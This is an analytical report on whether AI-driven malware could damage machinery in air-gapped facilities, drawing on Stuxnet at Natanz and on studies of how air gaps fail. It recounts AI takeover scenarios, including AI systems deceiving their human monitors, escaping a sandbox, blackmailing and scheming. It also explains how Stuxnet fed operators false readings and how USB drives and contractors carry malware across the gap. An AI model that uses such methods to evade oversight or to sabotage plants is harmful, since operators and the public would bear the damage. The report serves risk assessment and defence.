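# Could an AI cause physical damage through malware inside an air-gapped facility?

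## The scenario and the terms needed to judge it

An air-gapped facility is a plant, laboratory or military site whose computers have no link to the internet or any other outside network. Its operators accept the inconvenience because an intruder in those computers could wreck machinery or hurt people. Malware, which is software designed to do harm, usually spreads through the connections that an air gap removes. But in 2010 the public learned that malware called Stuxnet had reached an isolated uranium enrichment plant in Iran and caused centrifuges there to destroy themselves. Stuxnet was a worm, which spreads by itself, rather than a virus, which spreads by attaching itself to other files.

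Writers on the risks of advanced AI often cite the case in which software broke machines behind an air gap, because an AI system is also software and the case seems to show what one could do. They have in mind a cyber-physical attack, which is an attack through computers that causes physical damage or disruption. In this scenario, an AI system, acting alone or used by people, gets malware into an isolated facility. The malware then works without any contact with its sender and uses its control of computers to damage machines. The attack also requires a person or an AI that is able and willing to attempt it, and it fails if any one of these conditions is not met.

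### The objection that software has no body

Stuxnet usually enters the debate as a reply. *Memetic Judo #2*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, puts the objection in the mouth of an imagined sceptic: as long as nobody builds strong AI into robot bodies, its options for affecting the real world are "very limited". *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a LessWrong post of April 2023, reduces the thought to the observation that computers have no arms and legs. It lists Scott Aaronson, Michael Shermer and Noah Smith among the people who had recently found it inconceivable that a hostile AI could end the human race. (A commenter protested that Aaronson had asked for something narrower, a specific account of how GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 would do it.)

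Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes the point more seriously in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He pictures near-future AI systems as a country of geniuses in a datacenter, and he calls their lack of bodies "the best possible counterargument" to the fear that they could take over the world. He replies that the systems could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the building of robots. He also doubts that control requires a body, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

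Unlike a self-driving car, a machine behind an air gap does not take instructions over a network. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, answered Shermer by saying that the fingers of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be "any electronic device or process within reach". An air gap is meant to put devices out of reach. A sceptic can therefore accept that software without a body may do harm over a network, but still argue that it can do none where there is no network. Stuxnet appears to refute even this narrower claim, which makes it a more useful example than the many attacks on connected systems.

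### What writers take from the example

The most direct use is in *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?* (2022) by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The article lists seven ways an AI could gain power, beginning with hacking. It notes that Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges "completely disconnected from the internet", and that a Russian hack caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2016. Human hackers did this with their current abilities. The article then says that a highly capable AI "seems likely to be able to systematically hack almost any system on Earth", which is a large extrapolation from one plant. Besides the two attacks, its evidence is the large number of software flaws discovered each year and an expert's remark that professional testers frequently get into their clients' systems, including those of banks and national energy grids. Neither fact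 is specifically about air-gapped networks.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* draws on a different feature of the attack, the false readings that the worm showed to the plant's technicians. The post describes a scenario in which AI systems gain control of the companies hosting them, then of those companies' competitors, and finally of an automated economy. By then, the human experts who are supposed to monitor the systems see only what the systems show them. The comparison with Stuxnet is about deceiving supervisors, across a civilisation instead of in a control room, and does not involve the plant's isolation.

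*What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe* (2023) cites Stuxnet only as evidence that software can cause harm, alongside WannaCry, malware that disabled hospital equipment in 2017. The paper uses the word "software" where others would use "AI" because even the most dismissive skeptics accept that software exists and can cause harm.

Another argument is that an AI has so many ways to act that no single one matters much. *Memetic Judo #2* lists many of them, from hacking and fraud to bribery, blackmail and ordinary paid work online. It deliberately does not assume a superintelligence, and its conclusion holds without some of the entries. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar case under the heading *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* It argues that an AI has "many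 different channels" to the physical world and could pay, trick, blackmail or simply ask people for help, much as crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. With direct internet access, it could do anything a remote worker or hacker can do from a computer. But a remote worker cannot log in to an air-gapped plant, so most of these channels are unavailable there, and the important ones that remain depend on people.

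### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument from Stuxnet looks like this:

1. People damaged machinery in an isolated plant, and code did the damage.
2. An AI system can match the skills of those people, or soon will.
3. Whatever else those people had (money, time, helpers, knowledge of the plant, a way in), an AI system could obtain it or do without it.
4. Therefore an AI system could damage machinery in an isolated plant.

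Writers who use the example often don't state the claim about resources. The conclusion doesn't follow without that claim, because something other than skill may have made the attack possible.

Stuxnet is enough to refute the claim that software cannot cause physical harm at all, and no premise about AI has to be true. The imagined sceptic in *Memetic Judo #2* makes a weaker claim, that an AI without a body has very limited options. One success by a well-equipped human team does not refute that. To get from Stuxnet to a danger from AI, the claims about skill and about resources must both hold.

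Two commenters have questioned the resources assumed in such scenarios. One, replying to an article that 80,000 Hours cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that knowledge requires testing, so an untested plan will contain mistakes. That comment was about taking over the world, which nobody can rehearse. An attack on a single plant is far smaller, and the objection applies to it only to the extent that attackers cannot practise on something similar. The other, commenting on *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, observed that the AI in these stories kills through physical equipment such as robot factories and drones. If people keep control of the dangerous equipment, the AI cannot carry out that last step. An air gap is one way of trying to keep that control.

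### An isolated target or an isolated AI

"Without internet access" can describe the target or the AI. If the target is isolated, the AI may still have full internet access and be able to read manuals, write code and correspond with people, but it can't send anything to the plant over a network. If the AI is isolated on a sealed computer, it will have difficulty getting anything out, however easy the targets outside are to attack.

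In stories about an isolated AI, people often end the isolation themselves. 80,000 Hours retells one from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a powerful system behaves well in a sandbox (a closed test environment) until the researchers testing it, who notice nothing wrong, connect it to the internet. The supplement to the Yudkowsky and Soares book makes the related point that an AI is not really trapped on its owner's servers as long as it can interact with users.

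Stuxnet is evidence about isolated targets, so it has little bearing on that problem. Physical damage inside an air-gapped facility also mainly involves isolated targets. The cases overlap if malware carries an AI model into the plant, because the model would then be as cut off as any other code there.

### Who gives the orders

The AI could play three different roles in such an attack. It could be a tool for human attackers, who plan the operation, make the decisions and use the AI for help with code or unfamiliar documents. The relevant measure in that case is uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with the AI than without it. The AI could also be an agent that is given a goal by people and works out and carries out the steps itself. Or it could be an agent that pursues its own goals and attempts something no person asked for.

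Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the dangers of AI into four categories. One of these, malicious use, covers individuals or groups who intentionally use AIs to cause harm, and it includes both the tool and the agent under orders. Amodei similarly separates "misuse for destruction", where the danger comes from terrorists or other rogue actors using obedient AI systems, which he compares to a country of mercenaries, from "autonomy risks", where the danger comes from the systems' own goals. He rejects both the view that AI models will never do anything dangerous unprompted and the view that training must lead them to seek power. He thinks the record of deception, blackmail and scheming in AI systems contradicts the first, and that people who hold the second mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof.

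The hardest part of the scenario depends on whether the AI is helping human attackers or pursuing its own goals. Human attackers already have a motive and may have someone with physical access to the facility. If they lack skill, an AI might supply it. An AI pursuing its own goals would need a reason to attack the facility, and would have to get people to help or manage without them. Evidence that AI makes human attackers more capable is therefore weak evidence about an AI pursuing its own goals.

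### A pump, a sensor and a screen

In a small waterworks, a pump lifts water from a well into a tank. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with the level the operators want (the set point) and switches the pump's motor on or off. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (September 2023). Such loops run continuously, usually without human intervention, and each cycle lasts from milliseconds to minutes. An operator monitors the process on a screen and can change the set point there. Because the operator relies on readings that have passed through computers rather than seeing the water directly, false readings can deceive even an attentive operator.

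The controller in a plant like this is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and commands motors, valves and other equipment. Engineers load its instructions from a workstation on the plant's network. If the waterworks has thirty pump stations across a county, supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software gathers the readings from all of them at a control centre, displays them, and sends back the operators' commands. The computers, networks and controllers that run the process make up an industrial control system. Operational technology (OT) is the wider term for equipment and software that monitor or move physical machinery, including the heating and door locks of an office building. Information technology (IT) covers office systems such as e-mail and spreadsheets.

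If the controller fails and the pump keeps running, a safety system should bring the process to a safe state once it passes a limit. This system is separate from normal control. In the waterworks, it might be a second level sensor with its own logic that cuts the motor's power, or an overflow pipe with no electronics. NIST describes electronic safety systems as often independent of the control system, so that a failure in one does not disable the other. Engineers historically air-gapped them even from the rest of the plant's controls, but some modern designs let the two communicate or combine them in one device. Malware that commands the PLC therefore does not necessarily control what happens to the pump.

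The waterworks has an air gap when no cable or radio link joins its network to any other. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to an industry mailing list, quotes a draft wording under which two air-gapped systems have no physical or wireless connection and data crosses between them "only manually, under human control". When the software needs an update, for example, somebody carries it in on a memory stick or a laptop. A firewall, which filters the traffic between two connected networks, is not an air gap, however strict its rules.

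An attacker with access to a machine inside the network has a foothold. Much of what the attacker still needs to break a pump is process knowledge, which means understanding the engineering of that particular plant well enough to distinguish harmful changes from those that would only set off an alarm.

### When the scenario counts as plausible

People use "plausible" to mean anything from "not contradictory" to "probable". In this report, a scenario is plausible if every step has a known precedent or relies on a demonstrated capability, and the whole scenario is likely enough to plan for. A demonstration may come from a cyber range, a simulated network where people or AI systems attempt attacks under controlled conditions. Such a demonstration is weaker evidence than an event in a working plant.

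A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* distinguished exploratory engineering from forecasting. Exploratory engineering produces self-contained sketches of how something could work, often on assumptions that almost nobody expects to hold, while forecasting is about what will happen. A precedent for each step is enough for exploratory engineering, even if the precedents come from different attacks by different people. A forecast also needs the probability of the whole chain, which is the probability of the first step, times that of the second given that the first succeeded, and so on. For illustration, four steps at one chance in two give one in sixteen, while four at nine in ten give about two in three, so moderate differences at each step change the result a lot. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the problems in any one scenario are necessarily less likely than the overall risk. Each step's probability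 has to be conditional on the earlier steps because a team good enough to get into an isolated network is probably better than average at what comes next. Multiplying average success rates would therefore make the chain look less likely than it is.

"Likely enough to plan for" is a lower bar than "likely". A waterworks plans for floods it does not expect this year, and a plant that stores toxic chemicals has reason to plan for rarer events than one that stores only water. The likelihood of a success also depends on the number of attempts. If a single attempt has one chance in sixteen of succeeding, ten independent attempts have a nearly even chance of at least one success, so the number of people or systems that try can matter as much as the skill of any one of them.

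## What happened at Natanz

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz, a high-security complex about 300 kilometres south of Tehran. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations use slightly enriched uranium, but the same process can enrich it enough for a bomb. The plant uses gas centrifuges, tall cylinders whose rotors spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates very little, so Iran piped centrifuges together in groups of 164, called cascades, and ran many cascades side by side.

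The centrifuges at Natanz broke often. Iran's model, the IR-1, goes back to a European design of around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), Iran coped by building centrifuges faster than they crashed and by installing a protection system that shut a failing machine off from its neighbours while the rest kept running. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that officials close to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, put normal losses at up to ten percent a year. A saboteur could damage the rotors easily, and because some failed every week anyway, a few more failures would not look like an attack.

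### A third option

Most of what the public knows about the purpose of the attack comes from two books by journalists, David Sanger's *Confront and Conceal* and Kim Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day*. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) retells their story. The US government feared that enrichment would lead Iran to a nuclear weapon, and Israel was pressing for a strike on Natanz. With American troops already in Iraq, the Bush administration thought another use of force was politically untenable, but it also doubted that talks would satisfy Israel. President George W. Bush reportedly told his staff that he needed a third option, and the military's Strategic Command offered him a cyber operation, which became known as Olympic Games. The CIA was in overall charge, and the US National Security Agency and Israel's Unit 8200 took part.

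Langner notes that saboteurs had slipped doctored mechanical and electrical parts into the Iranian programme before Stuxnet. He thinks the planners of Stuxnet must have drawn on the same people, because both operations required the same knowledge of the plant.

Neither the United States nor Israel has openly admitted to the operation, and Aanonsen calls the sources on it "opaque and selectively available". Their quality also varies widely. The firmest evidence is the malware, because anyone with a copy can analyze it. The IAEA's inspection reports show how many centrifuges were installed and running. But almost everything known about what the planners wanted, who carried the malware in and what the operation cost comes from anonymous officials who talked to journalists.

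### Two versions of the malware

Stuxnet, the worm that became famous in 2010, had a predecessor, which researchers at the security company Symantec later found and named Stuxnet 0.5. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, report that it was in development by November 2005 and had been released by November 2007. In 2007 somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website where antivirus companies share suspicious files, but none of the companies understood what it was.

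This early version hardly spread, travelling only in project files, where engineers keep the programs for a plant's controllers. Once on the right controllers, it interfered with valves in the protection system, which raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges and strained the rotors. According to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), from the Institute for Science and International Security, the attack covered six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant, which could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying so many that the operators became suspicious. The institute, a Washington group that tracks nuclear programmes, also employed Albright and his co-authors. During the attack, the malware played earlier sensor readings back to the control room, so the staff and the automatic alarms both received normal readings.

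In 2009 the attackers introduced a new version that stressed the rotors by changing their speed at intervals instead of by manipulating the pressure. Langner finds the change odd because the older attack was about ten times as complex and much harder to notice. He speculates that other people had taken over the operation and worried less about being discovered, but the code isn't enough to confirm this.

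Retellings have mixed up the two versions. In the usual story, which Aanonsen repeats from Sanger, operators watched old recordings while the rotors broke apart. Langner found the recordings only in the earlier, pressure-based attack. The 2009 version deceived operators more crudely, by suspending the plant's own control program while it worked, so any screen that showed rotor speed would have kept displaying the last normal value. Because rotor speed is supposed to stay constant, a frozen number would have looked right. Langner points out that staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection in the hall.

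### A worm looking for one plant

The 2009 version was a true worm that copied itself across local networks and onto removable drives. It could infect ordinary Windows computers with no industrial role, but it did no physical harm on nearly all of them because it targeted a particular arrangement of equipment. It first searched for the software that engineers use to program a certain family of controllers, then checked what the controllers were connected to. According to Albright and colleagues, it looked for enough frequency converters, the power supplies that set a motor's speed, from two specific manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish. If it didn't find them, it did not interfere with the controllers' operation.

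The worm had to search for its target without help. The attackers could send instructions and updates to infected computers that had an internet connection, and an updated copy could then spread between machines inside a network, but they could not count on reaching the target computers. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (February 2011), they therefore built everything the sabotage required into the worm itself. This meant they had to decide what to damage, and when, before releasing it.

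The attackers also could not reverse those decisions. Langner found nothing in the malware that would have let them switch it off on a controller it had already infected. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked traffic to the attackers' servers, and from then on the worm ran entirely on its own.

### Discovery, and the story of the escape

On 17 June 2010 VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm. The later version was much easier to recognise as malicious than the earlier one, because it exploited several Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed and carried digital signatures made with stolen certificates. Other companies began to analyse it that summer. By the end of September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. The count included only machines that could reach the attackers' servers, so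 it left out any computer behind an air gap.

The worm was aimed at one plant but reached computers in more than 150 countries. According to a widely repeated story, a programming error let it escape when an engineer at Natanz connected his laptop to an infected controller, picked up the worm, and then went online. Langner says this cannot be true, because an infected controller held only the part of the malware that did the damage, not the part that spread. In his account, contractors carried the worm from client to client on their laptops, and it spread abroad through remote connections between companies.

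Symantec's data fit Langner's account better. Each copy of the worm contained a record of the computers it had passed through. The analysts used 3,280 copies to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organizations with a presence in Iran. They attributed the wider spread to those organizations' dealings with partners. If the attackers released the worm at companies outside the plant, it could have spread worldwide without escaping from Natanz.

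### Who carried it in

The same records give the best-documented account of how the worm got in. Symantec dates the ten first infections to between June 2009 and May 2010. The attackers reached one of the five organizations three times and another twice. In June 2009 the worm infected its first victim's computer only 12 hours after its makers finished that version, so they must have had a quick way to deliver it. In May 2010 a single USB stick infected three computers at one organization within a few hours.

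The evidence does not trace the worm all the way into the plant, however. Symantec never publicly named the five organizations, and its analysts had to assume that the target was close to them. They suggest that a contractor or an insider, knowingly or not, brought the worm in on a removable drive, but they call this "only speculation". Albright and colleagues suggest a variant in which Natanz employees infected their own computers online and then carried the worm to work.

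Langner is more confident about contractors. He argues that a plant like Natanz guards its own network well, but the engineering firms that service it do not guard theirs well, and their staff plug their laptops into the plant's most sensitive equipment. Someone had to put the 2007 version directly on a suitable machine or hand over an infected file, whereas the 2009 version could spread by itself through a contractor's network. To Langner, this change suggests that the attackers had lost a person or a channel they once relied on. This is only an inference from the code, but a reasonable one.

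Journalists later tried to identify that person. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, September 2019) reported that the CIA and Israel's Mossad had asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help in 2004. The AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company. He supplied data that the developers needed to fit their code to the plant, and then helped get the malware in. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, he either used a USB drive himself or infected the computer of an engineer who worked there. Zetter and Modderkolk's account of the man and his role relies on four unnamed intelligence sources.

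In January 2024 Modderkolk published a different account in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, in which the agent was Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer working in Dubai. According to the summary in *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024), the Dutch services recruited Van Sabben in 2005, and in 2007 he installed equipment at Natanz that contained the malware. The equipment was probably a water pump. NL Times adds that it is unclear whether he knew what he was carrying. The Dutch services told *de Volkskrant* that they could not comment on the substance, and Van Sabben died in an accident in Dubai in January 2009.

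The two Dutch stories have the same author and involve the same intelligence service, but they differ on the agent's nationality, his cover and the object that held the malware. There may have been two agents, or the later report may correct the earlier one. The pump is also a strange carrier, because if the 2007 version travelled only in project files, as McDonald and colleagues found, an engineer would still have had to open an infected file on a computer used to program the controllers. Wouter Scherpenisse, a doctoral researcher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, said in IO+'s *Operation Stuxnet* that the first version needed physical access, "possibly by Van Sabben", and that either a USB stick or a pump could have been used.

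Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked the government for a full timeline and asked whether the AIVD had known of Stuxnet at all (Tweede Kamer, 2024). According to Cyber Daily's summary of the newspaper's findings, the AIVD and its agent knew only that the operation would delay Iran's nuclear programme.

The Dutch reports need not contradict Symantec, because they concern the 2007 version of the malware, while Symantec's records concern the 2009 and 2010 versions. Van Sabben was dead by then. The attackers could have used an agent first and contractors later, which would match Langner's guess about a lost channel. The infections at the five organizations are well documented because the malware logged them. The contractors' role in carrying it into Natanz is inferred, and the accounts of the two agents rely on unnamed sources. But in every account, a person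 carried the malware across the air gap, knowingly or not.

### How much it broke

Albright and colleagues conclude from the IAEA's quarterly reports that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain. Writers quote this figure most often. In June 2009, 12 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant were enriching uranium. The number fell to ten by August and six by November. Some time in the following weeks the section had a serious breakdown, and inspectors then found 11 of its cascades disconnected.

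Other writers say that Stuxnet destroyed nearly a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, which may be the estimate of 1,000 in another form. One thousand is about 11.5 percent of the 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, and a quarter of the roughly 4,000 that were enriching. A fifth implies a total of about 5,000, closer to the number running than to the number installed. *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* gives a much higher figure of around 2,000, which the inspection data do not obviously support.

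Nobody outside Iran saw the malware break a centrifuge, so the evidence linking the worm to the losses is circumstantial, though fairly good. One of the motor speeds in the code almost exactly matches the normal speed of the IR-1, and the worm was spreading in Iran around the time of the losses. In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that enemies had used software to create problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". A few days earlier, however, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, had said that his staff caught the virus before it could do harm.

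The evidence also has gaps. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of frequency converter that the worm looked for. They also considered whether a batch of badly made centrifuges was the cause, though they found it hard to see why such machines would have run for so long before failing. Langner concedes that the problems in the inspection reports could in theory have had a different cause, since nobody has published how many controllers the worm infected. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and thinks that, in hindsight, the 2009 version may have benefited Iran overall.

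Output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were failing, and stayed up in the following months. Albright and colleagues reply that output was still far below what the machines should have achieved, so Iran may have missed its own targets. In November 2010 the IAEA reported an unexplained halt to enrichment at Natanz, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond asked in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (2010) whether Stuxnet was responsible. By February 2011 Albright's institute had concluded in a draft, quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), that the worm had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but had not stopped it or delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

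Estimates of the delay therefore depend on what was delayed. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the nuclear programme back two years. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, looks at the rate of enrichment and sees "at best" a temporary slow-down, in a passage quoted in an article from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. According to the same article, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. Stuxnet may have kept that stock from growing faster, but the effect inspectors recorded is probably much smaller than readers would expect if they know Stuxnet only as the worm that wrecked Iran's centrifuges.

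Even on a low estimate of the damage, isolation did not prevent it, so an air gap cannot be trusted completely. The case gives much less support to warnings of catastrophe, although the attackers did hold back. Langner calls Stuxnet "a low-yield weapon" and argues that they wanted to wear the centrifuges out and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. He says the pressure attack could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller if they had let it run. The small number of broken machines therefore does not show the most that malware could have done there. But it is uncertain whether the 2009 version could have done much more. Symantec's researchers told Albright and colleagues that they had found nothing in it to stop the plant from emptying gas out of the centrifuges in an emergency, so safety equipment that the worm did not control may have saved some of them.

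Langner also doubts that more destruction would have helped the attackers. Iran kept thousands of spare centrifuges in stock, and he thinks that even losing every running machine would not have delayed its nuclear program by more than the two years he already estimates for the attack. In 1981 an earthquake destroyed about 4,000 of Pakistan's centrifuges, and Pakistan still built a nuclear bomb.

### What the operation needed besides code

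Writing the code was probably not the largest part of the work. Symantec estimated that it might have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. That is at most five person-years of core development. The whole operation ran from 2005 or earlier until its discovery in 2010, and most of the other work it required was not programming.

The attackers had to know which controllers ran which equipment in a secret plant, how the cascades fitted together and what the normal readings looked like. Iran had not told even the IAEA's inspectors which frequency converters it used, so if Natanz was the target, the worm's makers knew more than the inspectors did. Langner suggests that whoever supplied the details of the pressure attack knew the plant intimately. A later report by the institute, quoted in the Iran Times, concluded that "only an insider could have obtained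 so much detail". Symantec leaves open the possibility that an early version of the malware stole the plans and sent them back to the attackers, though somebody would still have had to get that version inside.

The attackers also needed somewhere to test their malware. Symantec assumes they used a copy of the control equipment, which a well-funded company could buy. Langner argues that the two attacks would have affected empty centrifuges quite differently from full ones, so the developers must have tested them on a working cascade of IR-1s filled with real uranium gas. No criminal group could have built one. If he is right, the attackers avoided relying on an untested plan, which would contain mistakes, by building a replica of part of Natanz.

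The attackers needed someone with physical access to deliver the worm, and probably also to steal the certificates they used to sign parts of it. The certificates belonged to two companies with premises close to each other, and Symantec suspects that a thief physically entered both.

The operation also took money. *De Volkskrant* reported a cost of $1 billion, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Dutch engineer planted billion-dollar Stuxnet malware at Iran nuclear site*, but no government has confirmed that figure or published its own. The order of magnitude is at least believable for an operation that included agents, front companies, years of preparation and a test plant.

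The case shows that people who had all of this could damage an isolated plant with malware, but it leaves open whether the malware alone would have been enough. An AI system as capable as Stuxnet's programmers would have replaced only those five to ten people.

### Whether others could repeat it

Langner and Lindsay have drawn nearly opposite lessons from this list. Langner agrees that Stuxnet took the resources of a state, but he denies that later attacks must. He thinks that only the target was unique, and that the method can be taught and used anywhere. An attacker finds a physical weakness in a plant, then looks for a control system that can be made to exploit it. He expects imitators to avoid secret enrichment plants and choose plentiful, accessible targets, such as ordinary infrastructure, where they can tolerate frequent failures. In 2013 he counted roughly 30 countries with offensive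 cyber programmes and assumed they would copy what they had seen.

Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, argues that cyber weapons do not favour the weak. He writes that making one that reliably does physical damage is so complex that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally suppose. Such weapons add a little to the power of states that are already strong. They also suit an attacker who expects the victim not to hit back hard, as the United States could expect of Iran. A similar American attempt on North Korea reportedly failed, which would fit his view, since even the strongest state apparently could not repeat its success at will.

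Langner and Lindsay disagree less about air-gapped plants. The imitators Langner describes succeed by avoiding the hardest targets, which include well-guarded, isolated plants. His claim that state resources are unnecessary therefore applies mainly to easier targets, and both he and Lindsay expect an attack on a plant like Natanz to take a large and uncertain effort. Langner makes an important exception for gaining entry. He says nearly every industrial or military site depends on outside contractors, many of whom are excellent engineers with poor computer security. If so, entry may be easier to repeat than the intelligence gathering and testing.

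Lindsay has since changed how he frames the case. In the announcement of a later talk at the Hertie School, a university in Berlin, he objects to treating Stuxnet as a single event and describes it as part of covert campaigns that lasted two decades. The older sabotage with doctored parts and the reported use of Dutch agents both fit that description. If he is right, the agents, the front companies and the knowledge of Iran's suppliers were part of a long effort against one country, and an attacker with a copy of the code and a new target would have to rebuild much of it.

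## How well air gaps keep malware out

Whether somebody could carry malware into another facility, as happened at Natanz, depends first on whether that facility really has an air gap, because many networks that their owners call isolated are connected to something outside. It also depends on what goes in and out of the facility.

### Isolated on paper

Suppose the waterworks had no outside connection when it opened. Years later, a supplier fitted a mobile modem to one pump station so its engineers could read the controller remotely, and nobody added the modem to the network diagram. The manager still tells visitors, in good faith, that the system is air-gapped. The security company Insane Cyber describes such links in *The Air Gap Myth in a Post-Volt Typhoon World*, including undocumented modems and a data feed to an outside analytics company that somebody approved and then forgot. (Volt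 Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government links to China.) Insane Cyber writes that in its own assessments the real boundary between office and plant networks "rarely matches the diagram". It partly blames the belief in isolation, because people who trust the gap stop looking for connections.

Poor separation between IT and OT networks appears to be common. *Launched*, a summary of the industrial security company Dragos' 2026 report, reports that 81 percent of the company's assessments found this problem, and only 46 percent found adequate monitoring on the OT side. The companies assessed had hired Dragos, so they are not a random sample, and many probably never claimed to have an air gap.

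CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, found the same weakness when it and the Coast Guard searched one critical infrastructure organisation's network for intruders. They found no sign of intruders, but CISA also reported that the organisation's logging was insufficient, which makes intruders harder to detect.

*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a survey of 330 professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training company. About 31 percent said their organisation had no formal central list of remote access points to its operational technology (OT). An organisation without one can't be sure that it is isolated. About 22 percent reported a security incident in the past year, and half of those incidents involved unauthorized access from outside.

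Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026), based on work with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, reports the largest figure in circulation. It counts nearly 20 million OT-related devices directly on the internet in 2024, up from 6 million in 2023. (The company calls this a 332 percent increase, but its rounded totals give about 233 percent.) This count doesn't measure how many supposed air gaps are actually connected, because the owners of most of these devices may never have thought the devices were isolated.

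The share of supposed air gaps that are real is unknown, because none of these figures measures undocumented connections. Questionnaires miss connections that owners don't know about, and inspectors see only the sites that let them in. Still, the figures are bad enough that an owner's claim of an air gap shouldn't be accepted without an inspection.

### What has to cross anyway

Even a facility with no outside connection needs software, data and equipment to move in and out to keep running. Staff have to bring in patches from software suppliers and take out production records for managers and regulators, often on a drive that later comes back. When a controller fails, the replacement arrives with software already installed. *The Air Gap Myth and Reality*, published by ISA, a professional body for automation engineers, adds the examples of a consultant who comes to fix an expensive design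 fault and an employee who plugs in a phone to charge it.

Whenever a facility brings in software or equipment from outside, it relies on someone else's security. Malware can arrive in a software update if the vendor's network was compromised, or on a contractor's laptop that was infected elsewhere. Even a facility that carefully screens unfamiliar items may let these through because it was expecting them.

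Isolation also makes it harder to keep software current. An office computer can download updates overnight, but at an isolated plant somebody has to download each update, check it and carry it in, and may have to wait until the process stops to install it. Known flaws therefore tend to stay open longer, and malware that does get in may spread more easily than it would on a well-maintained office network. Installing every update wouldn't remove the risk, because any update carried in could bring malware with it.

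The rules are also weaker than they look because people don't always follow them. ISA cites "some studies" in which 60 percent of employees would plug in a USB drive they had found in the car park, and 90 percent would if it had an official logo, even though their organisations ran regular security training. These figures are a rough guide at most, since an employee who is careless with an office computer might be careful in a control room. But an attacker needs only one employee to make this mistake once.

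### Seventeen tools and one means of transport

Attackers have exploited these exchanges for about twenty years. The Slovak antivirus company ESET (2021) reviewed every publicly known set of malware built for air-gapped networks and counted 17, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 attacked Windows computers, did some form of spying, and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. The oldest may be USBStealer. SecurityWeek reports that one sample dates from 2005, nine years before researchers publicly described the malware.

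Most of these tools let the attackers stay away from the site. The attackers first infect a computer that has an internet connection, often by e-mail. When somebody plugs a drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive, and it reaches the isolated network when an employee uses the same drive inside. ESET calls such tools connected frameworks. In rarer cases the attack doesn't involve an online computer, and ESET concludes that somebody must have prepared the drive and collected the results in person.

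An AI could use the connected design without a human accomplice, because the employee who carries the drive doesn't have to know about the attack. The design only works if people regularly move drives between online and isolated computers, so a facility can block it by forbidding this.

ESET attributes all 17 tools to "advanced persistent threat" groups, skilled and patient teams that usually work for a government or with its support, and none to criminal gangs or lone hackers. Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage* names some of these groups, including Sednit, which made USBStealer and which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. Three of the tools are known only from Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents, and ESET has found no copies to analyse.

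The true number is probably higher, because ESET discovers new malware largely through reports from computers that run its products, and isolated computers send no reports. Several of the tools had been active for years before anyone exposed them. People have crossed air gaps repeatedly, but the success rate is unknown because nobody has a list of failed attempts.

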